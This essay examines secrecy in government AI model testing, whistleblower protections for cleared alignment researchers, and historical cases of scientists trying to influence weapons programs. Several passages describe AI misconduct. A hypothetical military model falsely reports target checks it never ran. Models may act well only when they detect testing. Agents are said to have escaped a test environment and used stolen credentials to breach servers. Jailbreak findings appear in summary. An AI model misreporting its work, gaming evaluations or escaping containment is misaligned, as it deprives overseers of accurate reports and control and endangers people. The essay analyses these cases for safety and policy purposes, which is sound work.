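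The framework under which the government sees new models is mostly secret. A June 2026 executive order called for voluntary early access to leading models, up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's approach as ad hoc. In early November, The Information reported that officials would not release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement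 to a secret regulatory regime.

This secrecy is hard to justify on security grounds, because an attacker gains little from learning which agency tests a model, what standard it applies or how a company can appeal. Without those facts, a safety researcher can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason, and other companies can't learn what to fix.

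The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more, but selectively. In its first results, published in May 2024, it replaced the names of five models with colors and reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It has also released its testing software, Inspect, so that anyone can run similar tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows how much a tester can disclose without helping an attacker. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Readers learned that safeguards had improved a great deal and that experts could still defeat them, but not how to defeat them. Customers can't use such results to choose a safer model, though, unless the institute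 names the models.

Testers can disclose least about nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company and has never had a clearance. A company therefore can't safely write the correct answers needed to grade a model on this subject. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for this kind of knowledge. Anthropic has said it does not publish the results.

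In August 2025 the two organizations announced a classifier they had built together to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. They reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. The figure is useful, but outsiders can't check whether the test questions resembled those a real weapons program would ask. They probably have to accept that, because publishing realistic questions could teach somebody what to look for.

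### Weighing secrecy against outside correction

Some safety findings would clearly help attackers, such as a working jailbreak for a model that can design a pathogen, or a list of the requests that a military network's monitors fail to catch. Testers also have a reason for secrecy that cryptographers lack. Companies train models on text from the internet, so a published test may end up in the training data, and a later model could do well because it has seen the questions.

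Secret research still gets some review. Peacock and colleagues observed in 2007 that the security world has its own universities, institutes and peer-reviewed publications, and cleared scientists do find one another's mistakes. But few of them work on any one subject, many work for the same agency, and a reviewer whose next contract depends on the program may be more hesitant than an outside critic to call it unsafe.

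The value of outside review depends on how hard a result is to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result was much harder to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, a human expert would need to confirm that it proved the right theorem.

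Claims that a model is safe are more like the AES result. Testers can prove with one example that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe, so readers have to know what the testers tried, how hard they tried and whether the tests matched real use.

Suppose a government announces that a model passed its tests for giving dangerous help with a radiological weapon. If the testers made 200 independent attempts to get such help and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. (With no successes in *n* attempts, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range is roughly 3/*n*.) Someone who could make 1,000 similar attempts might then succeed 15 times. If the testers had made 20,000 attempts, the upper limit would be 0.015 percent, and the same person would probably not succeed at all. Publishing the number of attempts would let readers distinguish these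 cases, which the announcement alone does not, and would give an attacker almost no information about which prompts to use.

Withholding a result about alignment can also harm people outside the program. Companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so if one model learns to behave well only when it detects a test, others may do the same. If the report is secret, one agency might fix its own system while hospitals, banks and other armies keep using models with the same fault. A weakness in a particular network's settings affects fewer people, so it is a better candidate for secrecy.

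The case for secrecy is strongest for prompts, attack methods and the details of unrepaired systems. It is much weaker for the facts people need to judge an assurance: who tested the model, how many attempts they made, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the model failed. An adversary may learn something even from a bare report of failure, if only that the system is worth attacking, so delaying such a report can be reasonable.

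The US center handled one such case well in 2025. It found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer, that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said that the attack worked about half the time and that it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI and the center then described the problem publicly. A fault in a model on a classified network may take much longer to fix, and the agency may never have to announce the fix. Without a deadline, a delay in publication meant to protect users can become permanent, and the researcher who found the fault has no right to end it.

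## What can a researcher do about a danger that is classified?

A researcher who is not allowed to publish a fault can still report it to certain people, and US law forbids retaliation for some of these reports. The level of protection depends on who receives the report, which agency the work is for, and whether anyone has broken a rule.

In an imagined case, a company's AI model runs on a classified military network, where it compares lists of map coordinates with a database of hospitals, schools and other places that troops must not attack. An alignment researcher at the company, who has a security clearance, checks the model's reports against the network's logs. In 30 of 1,000 runs, the model reported checks it never made. The researcher wants to suspend the tool. The manager keeps it running while engineers look for a fix, reasoning that officers review the coordinates anyway and that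 the customer has a deadline.

An agency's insider-risk program would have a procedure for a human analyst who falsified reports. But most of the rules behind these programs define an insider as a person, as Apollo Research points out, so they cover the researcher but may not cover a model that misreports its work.

### Illegal decisions and dangerous ones

The manager has probably broken no law. He weighed a known fault against a deadline and made a debatable choice. Alignment researchers will face this situation more often than clearly illegal conduct, because few laws specify how reliable or truthful a model must be.

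The law protects reports of illegality best, because the employee can point to a rule. An employee who reports a danger that involves no violation generally has to show a reasonable belief that the danger is "substantial and specific". According to DeVine's history for Congress, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024), the protections in the intelligence agencies don't cover policy disputes or management disagreements. The company in the imagined case would almost certainly call the dispute a management disagreement.

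A case from ordinary federal employment shows that a lawful decision can still count as a danger. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that short staffing had made parks and a busy parkway less safe. The government fired her. An appeals court told the board that hears federal employees' appeals to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2011 the board ordered the government to reinstate her.

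Those questions are a good guide to writing the report. "The model skipped 3 percent of its checks, officers repeat only some of them, and the next list goes out on Thursday" describes a specific danger. A manager can easily dismiss "Nobody understands this model well enough to rely on it" as an opinion, though it may be the more important concern. Many worries about alignment are this general, so the researcher will need to find the particular failure that makes the worry concrete.

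A researcher can also read the contract before assuming the decision is lawful. If the company promised accurate logs, or passed an acceptance test partly because the model misreported its results, concealing the fault could be fraud.

### The supervisor and the company's safety body

The researcher may give the details only to people who are cleared for the material and need it for their work, usually including the supervisor. The report should be in writing and stay on the classified system, because notes on a private phone could themselves be a security violation.

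The main protection for defense contractors' staff is section 4701 of the federal code on the armed forces, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It bars employers from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for reporting a violation of law related to a defense contract, gross mismanagement of such a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers subcontractors and holders of defense grants. The statute does not define "public", so a company might argue that patients in a foreign hospital don't count.

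The protection covers a report made inside the company only if it goes to someone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. A manager whose job is to deliver the product may not qualify. Talking to the manager first is still sensible, since it is the quickest way to get the tool fixed, but the researcher should also send the same report to the compliance office or to a safety body with the power to investigate.

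The members of that safety body may not have clearances. Under the rules for cleared companies, the senior manager, the chair of the board and the security officer normally need them, but the company can formally exclude other directors from classified information. A safety committee might therefore have to vote on a fault that only one member is allowed to hear about. The researcher could ask the security officer what the other members can be told, which might be only that there is a serious disagreement and that someone with a clearance should look into it. A company could avoid the problem by getting clearances for several committee members before it takes the contract.

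If the committee backs the manager, the researcher may be tempted to consult an outside evaluator. Giving classified details to an evaluator who lacks a clearance would probably be a crime. Recent events at OpenAI suggest that contacting an outside evaluator can be risky even when no classified information is involved.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

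The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It did not publicly specify the violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

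The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three denied leaking to the press. They also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

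On October 29, twenty House Democrats sent a letter asking what the three OpenAI researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers say they never gave confidential company information to outsiders.

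The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages could be a way to hide a breach of company rules or an ordinary habit of people who care about privacy, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. But because OpenAI hasn't given details, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the cautious ones will talk to evaluators less.

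The lawmakers' letter also describes a warning that resembles the imagined case. Months before the breach, two employees told OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the release schedule. The lawmakers attributed this account to The New York Times.

Section 4701 might not have helped someone in Korbak's position, even on a defense contract. Its list of people who may receive a protected report does not include outside evaluators, and an evaluator hired by the company could qualify only if the list's categories were read very broadly.

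### The inspector general

An inspector general investigates waste, abuse and illegality inside an agency and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. The inspector general's office can receive classified complaints, though the researcher should ask for a secure way to send one before giving any details.

Which inspector general to approach depends on the customer. If the model serves an ordinary military command, the researcher can go to the Department of War's inspector general and rely on section 4701. That section excludes the intelligence agencies, as well as reports by their contractors' staff that relate to an intelligence agency's activity or arise from work for one. One model might serve both a supply unit and the NSA on the same network, and a researcher in a compartmented program may not know which of them uses the faulty tool. The researcher could ask the inspector general's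 office which law applies before filing a complaint.

If the company demotes the researcher for reporting, the researcher has three years under section 4701 to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate, or up to 360 if the researcher agrees. The Department then has 30 days to decide. It can order the company to restore the job and pay lost wages and legal costs. If the Department refuses, or 210 days pass without a decision, the researcher can usually sue the company before a jury. The company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted the researcher anyway. An official's request for the demotion is not a defense unless the official had the authority to order it and left the company no choice.

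These remedies are strong, but they address the retaliation, not the fault in the model. The inspector general can also investigate the fault and recommend a change, but the tool may keep running in the meantime.

Intelligence staff and contractors had much less protection until recently. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave them a procedure for reporting but did not specifically forbid retaliation. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 of 2012 created the first specific protections, covering both jobs and security clearances, and Congress wrote them into law in the intelligence authorization act for 2014. *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections Selected Excerpts*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, indicates that contractors' employees gained coverage in 2018.

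An intelligence agency also has an easier defense than a defense contractor. It can justify dismissing someone or revoking their clearance by showing that it would more likely than not have done so without the report. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* that the protections are "toothless" without an independent body to enforce them. The inspectors general are not fully secure either, since President Trump removed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

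### The congressional committees

A defense contractor's employee may take a report to any member of Congress or to a committee's representative, and section 4701 does not require a complaint to the inspector general first. Secrecy rules still apply. Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their position, but their aides need clearances, and few members' offices are equipped to receive classified documents. The armed services committees have cleared staff and secure rooms, so a researcher would do better to call one of these committees, without giving details, and ask how to proceed.

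The procedure is much stricter in intelligence work. Under the 1998 act, a researcher with an "urgent concern" for Congress reports it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven more days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. At the Department's own intelligence agencies, including the NSA, passing the complaint to the Department's inspector general can take another week. As DeVine explains, complainants at those agencies may tell a member of the intelligence committees that they have filed a complaint, and when, but the member doesn't learn what it is about.

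If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or reports it inaccurately, the researcher can go to the committees directly. The researcher first has to notify the head of the agency through the inspector general, and then follow the head's instructions on protecting secrets. No court can review how the agency handles the complaint.

In 2019 an official used this channel to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. The complaint later led to Trump's impeachment. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

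An urgent concern can be a "serious or flagrant problem" or a deficiency in an intelligence activity, even if nobody has broken the law, so a complaint that a model reports checks it never made should qualify. Differences of opinion about public policy don't count, which probably rules out a complaint that spies shouldn't use AI to choose targets.

A committee that takes the complaint seriously can question officials in a closed session, demand documents and threaten to cut the program's budget. It can't switch off the model, and a member who finds the complaint persuasive may not be able to tell voters why.

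### The press

The statutes do not protect anyone who gives classified information to a journalist. A researcher who does so could lose their clearance and job, and face prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917. Courts have not accepted the defense that a disclosure served the public. In 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for giving a reporter classified documents about American drone strikes.

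One can still make a moral argument for going to the press if every lawful channel has failed and people may die. But the researcher sees only part of the program and may not know that officers have already stopped relying on the tool. An enemy could also exploit the published details, for instance by altering the database that the model fails to consult. The researcher has to weigh all this alone, and the law punishes the disclosure even if the judgment turns out to be right.

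The researcher can talk to reporters about AI safety in general, subject to prepublication review, or resign in protest. Neither would let the researcher tell the public about the classified danger.

### Why losing a clearance can end a career

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Navy submarine facility. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then fired him because the job required one. He appealed to the board that reviews federal dismissals. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but could not decide whether Egan deserved the clearance.

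The majority reasoned that a clearance depends on predicting what someone might do with secrets, and that neither an outside board nor a court is well placed to second-guess that prediction. This deference is sensible in many ordinary cases, but it also lets an official punish a whistleblower by questioning their reliability, a judgment that courts are very reluctant to examine.

In the imagined case, the agency might suspend the researcher's clearance while it looks into a possible security violation. The researcher would lose access to the network the same day, and colleagues could no longer discuss the work with them. The company couldn't assign the researcher to the contract, so it would offer unpaid leave or a minor role elsewhere. The researcher would not have been fired, and the company could truthfully say that it was only following the government's decision.

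Finding another cleared job is difficult because an employer has to sponsor the clearance, and few will do so for someone with an unresolved suspension. If the researcher resigns, the agency may stop reviewing the case, which leaves the suspension on record without a finding. An AI researcher can look for work at universities and commercial laboratories that hire people without clearances, an option that a career intelligence analyst may lack. The researcher would still lose any chance of working on the classified system whose faults they know best.

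Directive 19 and the later statutes forbid agencies from using clearance decisions as reprisals. The researcher can appeal within the agency and then ask for a review by a panel of inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy, and the agency's head may decline it. Section 4701 does not mention clearances. An order to reinstate the researcher does little good if the job requires a clearance the researcher no longer has.

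Courts have allowed a few lawsuits that involve security clearances. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), a federal appeals court in California let an engineer sue for discrimination because he claimed that his employer had kept other engineers who also lacked clearances. The court could examine how the company applied its rule without deciding whether the government was right to deny him a clearance. A researcher who suspects retaliation therefore has reason to find out how the company treated other people in the same position.

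### Laws written for AI, and the British approach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of leading AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person in the company who can investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

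The law does little for classified work. It covers only dangers that involve a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which probably rules out most military uses. A state law also can't authorize anyone to give federal secrets to California's attorney general. The law may help in one situation, where the researcher can reproduce the false reports in the company's public model using invented data. The researcher can then use the anonymous channel to report that version of the fault, provided the facts shared are not themselves classified.

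Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025. The bill would forbid retaliation against people who report AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, including a danger to national security. That comes closer to the imagined case than most existing law does. Grassley has argued that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from coming forward, and 22 groups wrote in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

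The bill has not become law. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) still showed no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, it probably would not let an uncleared official hear classified information or stop an agency from withdrawing a clearance, because it is an employment bill.

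The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects reports of danger more broadly. A worker who reasonably believes that any individual's health or safety is at risk can make a protected report in the public interest, without showing that anyone broke the law. But the report is not protected if making it is a crime, and the Act excludes the armed forces and the staff of the three main intelligence agencies.

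The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes many unauthorized disclosures by officials and government contractors a crime. It has no public interest defense, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5. A cleared researcher at a British AI company could therefore report the fault through authorized channels but not to a newspaper. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed a public interest defense and an independent commissioner to receive such complaints. Parliament included neither in the National Security Act 2023.

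## Do scientists inside a program change what it does?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect the person who reports a fault and do little to get the fault fixed. A researcher who joins a national security program hoping to make it safer therefore has to persuade the people who run it. Scientists have tried this many times, and in a few cases enough documents have become public to show who heard their objections and what happened afterward.

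### The physicists and the atomic bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready. On June 11, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report for the government on what to do next.

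Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, and then use it against Japan only if the United Nations and the American public agreed. Their reasoning was largely strategic. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons, and that secrecy wouldn't protect the country for long. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

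According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Franck took the report to Washington the next day, but an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. A military censor later inked out one sentence and softened another, in which the scientists had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone".

The government also consulted a panel of four senior project physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who considered and rejected a demonstration of the bomb. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton), they wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They also said they had no special competence in political and military problems. On June 1, ten days before Franck's group finished writing, Stimson's advisory committee had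 already recommended that the United States use the bomb on Japan without warning.

Leo Szilard, a member of that group, then tried to reach President Truman with a petition that had 69 co-signers. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard argued in a letter to colleagues at other sites that if they stayed silent, they would have less excuse than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis (*Szilard Petition, cover letter*; Szilard, 1945).

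General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) traces it from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and finally to Groves. Groves did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Secrecy had also kept the list of signers short. Many employees did not know they were making a bomb, and at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee the military stopped people from collecting signatures.

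Sending the petition by a faster route might not have changed the outcome. On July 26 the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's government dismissed them. Truman could have replied that he had met most of the petition's condition, although the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or the emperor's future.

Few of the signers of Szilard's petition continued in weapons work after the war. Some could not get a clearance, and others no longer wanted to do the work. Gene Dannen, who published a transcript of the petition, found two later government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Dannen concluded that officials probably used the lists for retaliation.

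The dissenters had more success once they could speak publicly, but by then the United States had destroyed two cities. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, co-founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. In 1946, project scientists, whose inside knowledge made them credible, helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control.

#### Joseph Rotblat's departure

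Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left before the bomb was finished. He had joined to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the security chief had a thick file accusing him of spying. The chief admitted the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

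Rotblat's departure may not have been purely a matter of conscience. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and the head of the British team had diplomatic reasons to send its foreign members home. This makes him a less perfect example of a scientist who simply walked out, though it doesn't cast doubt on his convictions.

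Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on the bomb, which the project tested seven months later. It could not influence his colleagues either, since he was not allowed to explain it to them, and he did not publish his reasons until 1985. Leaving did free him to move into medical physics and help found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

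Rotblat also asked colleagues who shared his original motive why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Anyone who joins a program intending to leave if its purpose changes may find new reasons to stay.

### JASON and the Vietnam War

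Szilard could not get a petition to the president's desk, but the members of JASON could discuss their reports with the secretary of defense. JASON is a group of academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960. Its members met each summer and largely chose their own subjects. According to *An Insider's Account*, Seymour Deitchman, who worked with the group during its 1966 summer study on Vietnam, never knew the Pentagon to reject a subject. That study began because members doubted that bombing North Vietnam was achieving anything.

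#### The study of nuclear weapons

In Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, the physicist Freeman Dyson recalls hearing General Maxwell Taylor, a military adviser to President Johnson, say at a party that it might be fun to "drop a nuke once in a while" to see how the other side reacted. The remark alarmed Dyson and three other JASON members, so in the summer of 1966 they analyzed what would happen if the United States used small nuclear weapons in the war. Their report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues), is dated March 1967.

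The U.S. scientists who studied using nuclear weapons in Vietnam found that the enemy's dispersed forces offered few good targets, while American troops depended on large bases and ports that nuclear weapons could easily destroy. Using such weapons would therefore bring no military advantage "commensurate with its political cost" (quoted in Kucia, *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*).

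The scientists deliberately left ethics out of the report. In *What is JASON?*, Steven Weinberg explains that moral arguments would have made readers doubt the group's impartiality, and that officials would have thought themselves just as able as the scientists to make moral judgments. He insists that the analysis was honest, but admits that the conclusions were roughly what the group expected and that he would not have helped write the report if he had expected different ones. Officers could check the military reasoning for themselves, which is a good safeguard, but they could not know that at least one of the scientists would have declined to write a report favoring nuclear weapons.

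Nobody knows whether the report had any effect. Weinberg and Dyson never found out. Deitchman thinks it worked, because he heard no more talk of nuclear weapons when he returned to the Pentagon that autumn. But military leaders again considered using them in early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops besieged the Marine base at Khe Sanh. Levi notes in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that officials dropped the idea of using nuclear weapons after the 1967 report, but that nobody knows how seriously they had considered it.

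Secrecy hurt Dyson and his co-authors. Their report was classified, but its title was not, so colleagues in Europe assumed they had been planning a nuclear war. The Pentagon released the text only after a research institute had waited 19 years for an answer to its request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*.

#### The electronic barrier

The same summer study had a much clearer effect, though not the one the scientists wanted. JASON's analysis of the bombing was damning, and the Pentagon's own history credited it with a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972). As an alternative, the scientists designed a barrier against the troops and supplies moving south along the Ho Chi Minh trail. Aircraft would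 scatter acoustic sensors and tiny bombs that exploded when stepped on or driven over. A computer would locate the noise and direct air strikes to it, as Tal describes in *Science Magazine on "Project Jason"* (1992).

Deitchman recalls that the scientists told McNamara the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success, and that McNamara decided to try it anyway. His *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (McNamara) recommended assigning 10,000 to 20,000 troops to it, at a cost of about $1 billion. But *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968* recounts that he was losing influence with Johnson, and the bombing of the North continued for two more years. The scientists had proposed the barrier to reduce the bombing, but the government used it as another way to find targets.

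Deitchman thinks the sensors helped save the Marines at Khe Sanh. Science for the People, a group of antiwar scientists, argued in 1972 that the technology had let the government keep American casualties low while continuing to devastate Indochina. Both may be true, because a tool that spares a country's own soldiers also makes a war easier for its voters to tolerate.

Dyson later denied that the barrier was really a JASON project and attributed it to a separate group in Massachusetts. But the title page of *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) names the JASON Division and lists several of its members as authors.

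Some members of JASON resigned over the Vietnam War. One of them, the astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter, did not want to be associated with a government that was doing such bad things. Dyson had concluded from working for the British bomber force in the Second World War that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it. His position makes sense if talking can change what the government does, but JASON convinced the secretary of defense on the bombing and still did not change the policy.

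### A Navy psychologist and a Navy lawyer

At Guantánamo, an insider's objection did stop something. On December 2, 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved harsh interrogation techniques for the prison, including stress positions, isolation, forced nudity, and the use of prisoners' phobias, such as a fear of dogs. Michael Gelles, the chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service and later a member of the APA's task force, studied records of the interrogations and concluded that the methods were abusive and unlikely to produce reliable information. He also warned of "force drift", the tendency of interrogators who have used some force to use more when it fails.

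Gelles took this to the service's director, David Brant, who would not let his agents take part in abuse. On December 17 Brant went to Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel. Mora described what followed in a July 2004 memorandum. He raised the matter with the Defense Department's general counsel, William Haynes, on December 20, and learned in January that the abuse was continuing. On January 15, 2003, he sent Haynes a draft memo that called the techniques cruel and unusual at best and torture at worst. He said he would sign it that afternoon unless the Department suspended the techniques. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval the same day.

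The success was partial. Interrogators had already used the harsh methods on one prisoner, Mohammed al-Qahtani, for about seven weeks. Rumsfeld set up a working group to review the rules, and the Justice Department gave it an opinion that put very few limits on interrogators. Mora objected again. In April Rumsfeld approved a milder list of 24 techniques but allowed requests to go further. In August he approved a special plan for another prisoner, Mohamedou Ould Slahi. Mora was not shown the group's final report and learned of it only in 2004. A Senate inquiry later found that the December techniques had also spread to Afghanistan and Iraq.

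### Why some insiders had influence

Peacock and colleagues write that advising the US government in the Second World War led Alexander Leighton to conclude that an administrator uses social science as a drunk uses a lamppost, "for support rather than illumination".

Deitchman saw something like this in 1966, when JASON's scientists told John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistant secretaries, that the data on enemy losses were too poor to show whether his strategy was working. McNaughton complained that the scientists had failed to prove it was a winning strategy, and did not take the poor data as a reason to reconsider it.

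Leighton's remark also fits the decision to use the atomic bomb, since the government could cite Oppenheimer's panel and ignore Franck's committee. But it doesn't explain why Rumsfeld gave way to Mora, or why McNamara accepted unwelcome findings about the bombing of North Vietnam.

Access to a decision-maker explains part of the difference. McNamara had read JASON's report before the scientists arrived and questioned them about pages he had marked, while Szilard's petition reached only an assistant. But McNamara could not impose his view on Johnson, so access to him gave the scientists less influence than it seemed to.

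The JASON study was well timed because the idea of using nuclear weapons was still only informal talk, and officials could drop it without admitting a mistake. Franck's group wrote after Stimson's committee had made its recommendation and the country had spent about $2 billion on the project. Mora acted after Rumsfeld had signed an order, which is usually late. He succeeded partly because the order was only six weeks old and few people outside the Department knew about it.

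**The right to say no** also helps. JASON's members had university jobs and could refuse a topic or resign without losing their income. Brant could keep his agents out of abusive interrogations. By contrast, most of the people who signed Szilard's petition worked for the project they were criticizing.

Gelles's most important advantage may have been an ally with legal authority. A general can overrule a psychologist's opinion that an interrogation method doesn't work. But a signed warning from the Navy's general counsel would have proved that the Department's leaders knew the methods might be illegal, and they could have faced consequences for ignoring it. An alignment researcher's finding that a model is unreliable can be overruled in much the same way as the psychologist's opinion, unless a law or contract requires the model to be reliable.

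These cases may not be typical. An insider who quietly talks an official out of a bad idea leaves little for historians to find, and so does one who gradually stops objecting. Peacock and colleagues warned that anthropologists in closed military settings may start to shape their analysis and advice to fit the institution. Someone who does this may sincerely report having a lot of influence.

### Would refusing make military AI less safe?

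Supporters of military alignment research often appeal to replaceability, the idea that a researcher should compare taking a post with what would happen if someone else took it. The organizers of AICRAFT, a DARPA-funded pilot project, made this argument when they told a critic that the Department of War would build AI systems with or without alignment researchers. They accused objectors of caring more about avoiding personal complicity than about results.

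Rotblat's case supports the organizers' prediction, because the Manhattan Project finished the bomb without him. But the organizers also said that alignment researchers are scarce. If so, there may be nobody to replace a researcher who declines, and researchers' help could affect which systems the military can use as well as how safe those systems are.

CNAS gives the fullest account of why the military needs this help. Ordinary weapons software already kills people by mistake. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. Engineers can at least trace the rules in such software, whereas a neural network learns its behavior from examples and may learn the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent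 still went to the right-hand end. War constantly produces situations that a model wasn't trained on. Companies competing for customers may also not spend enough on the problem.

But CNAS also expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military use of AI. As models improve, commanders will want to give them more data and authority, and will hold back mainly because they can't rely on the models. If so, a researcher who makes a model more reliable removes a major reason for restraint.

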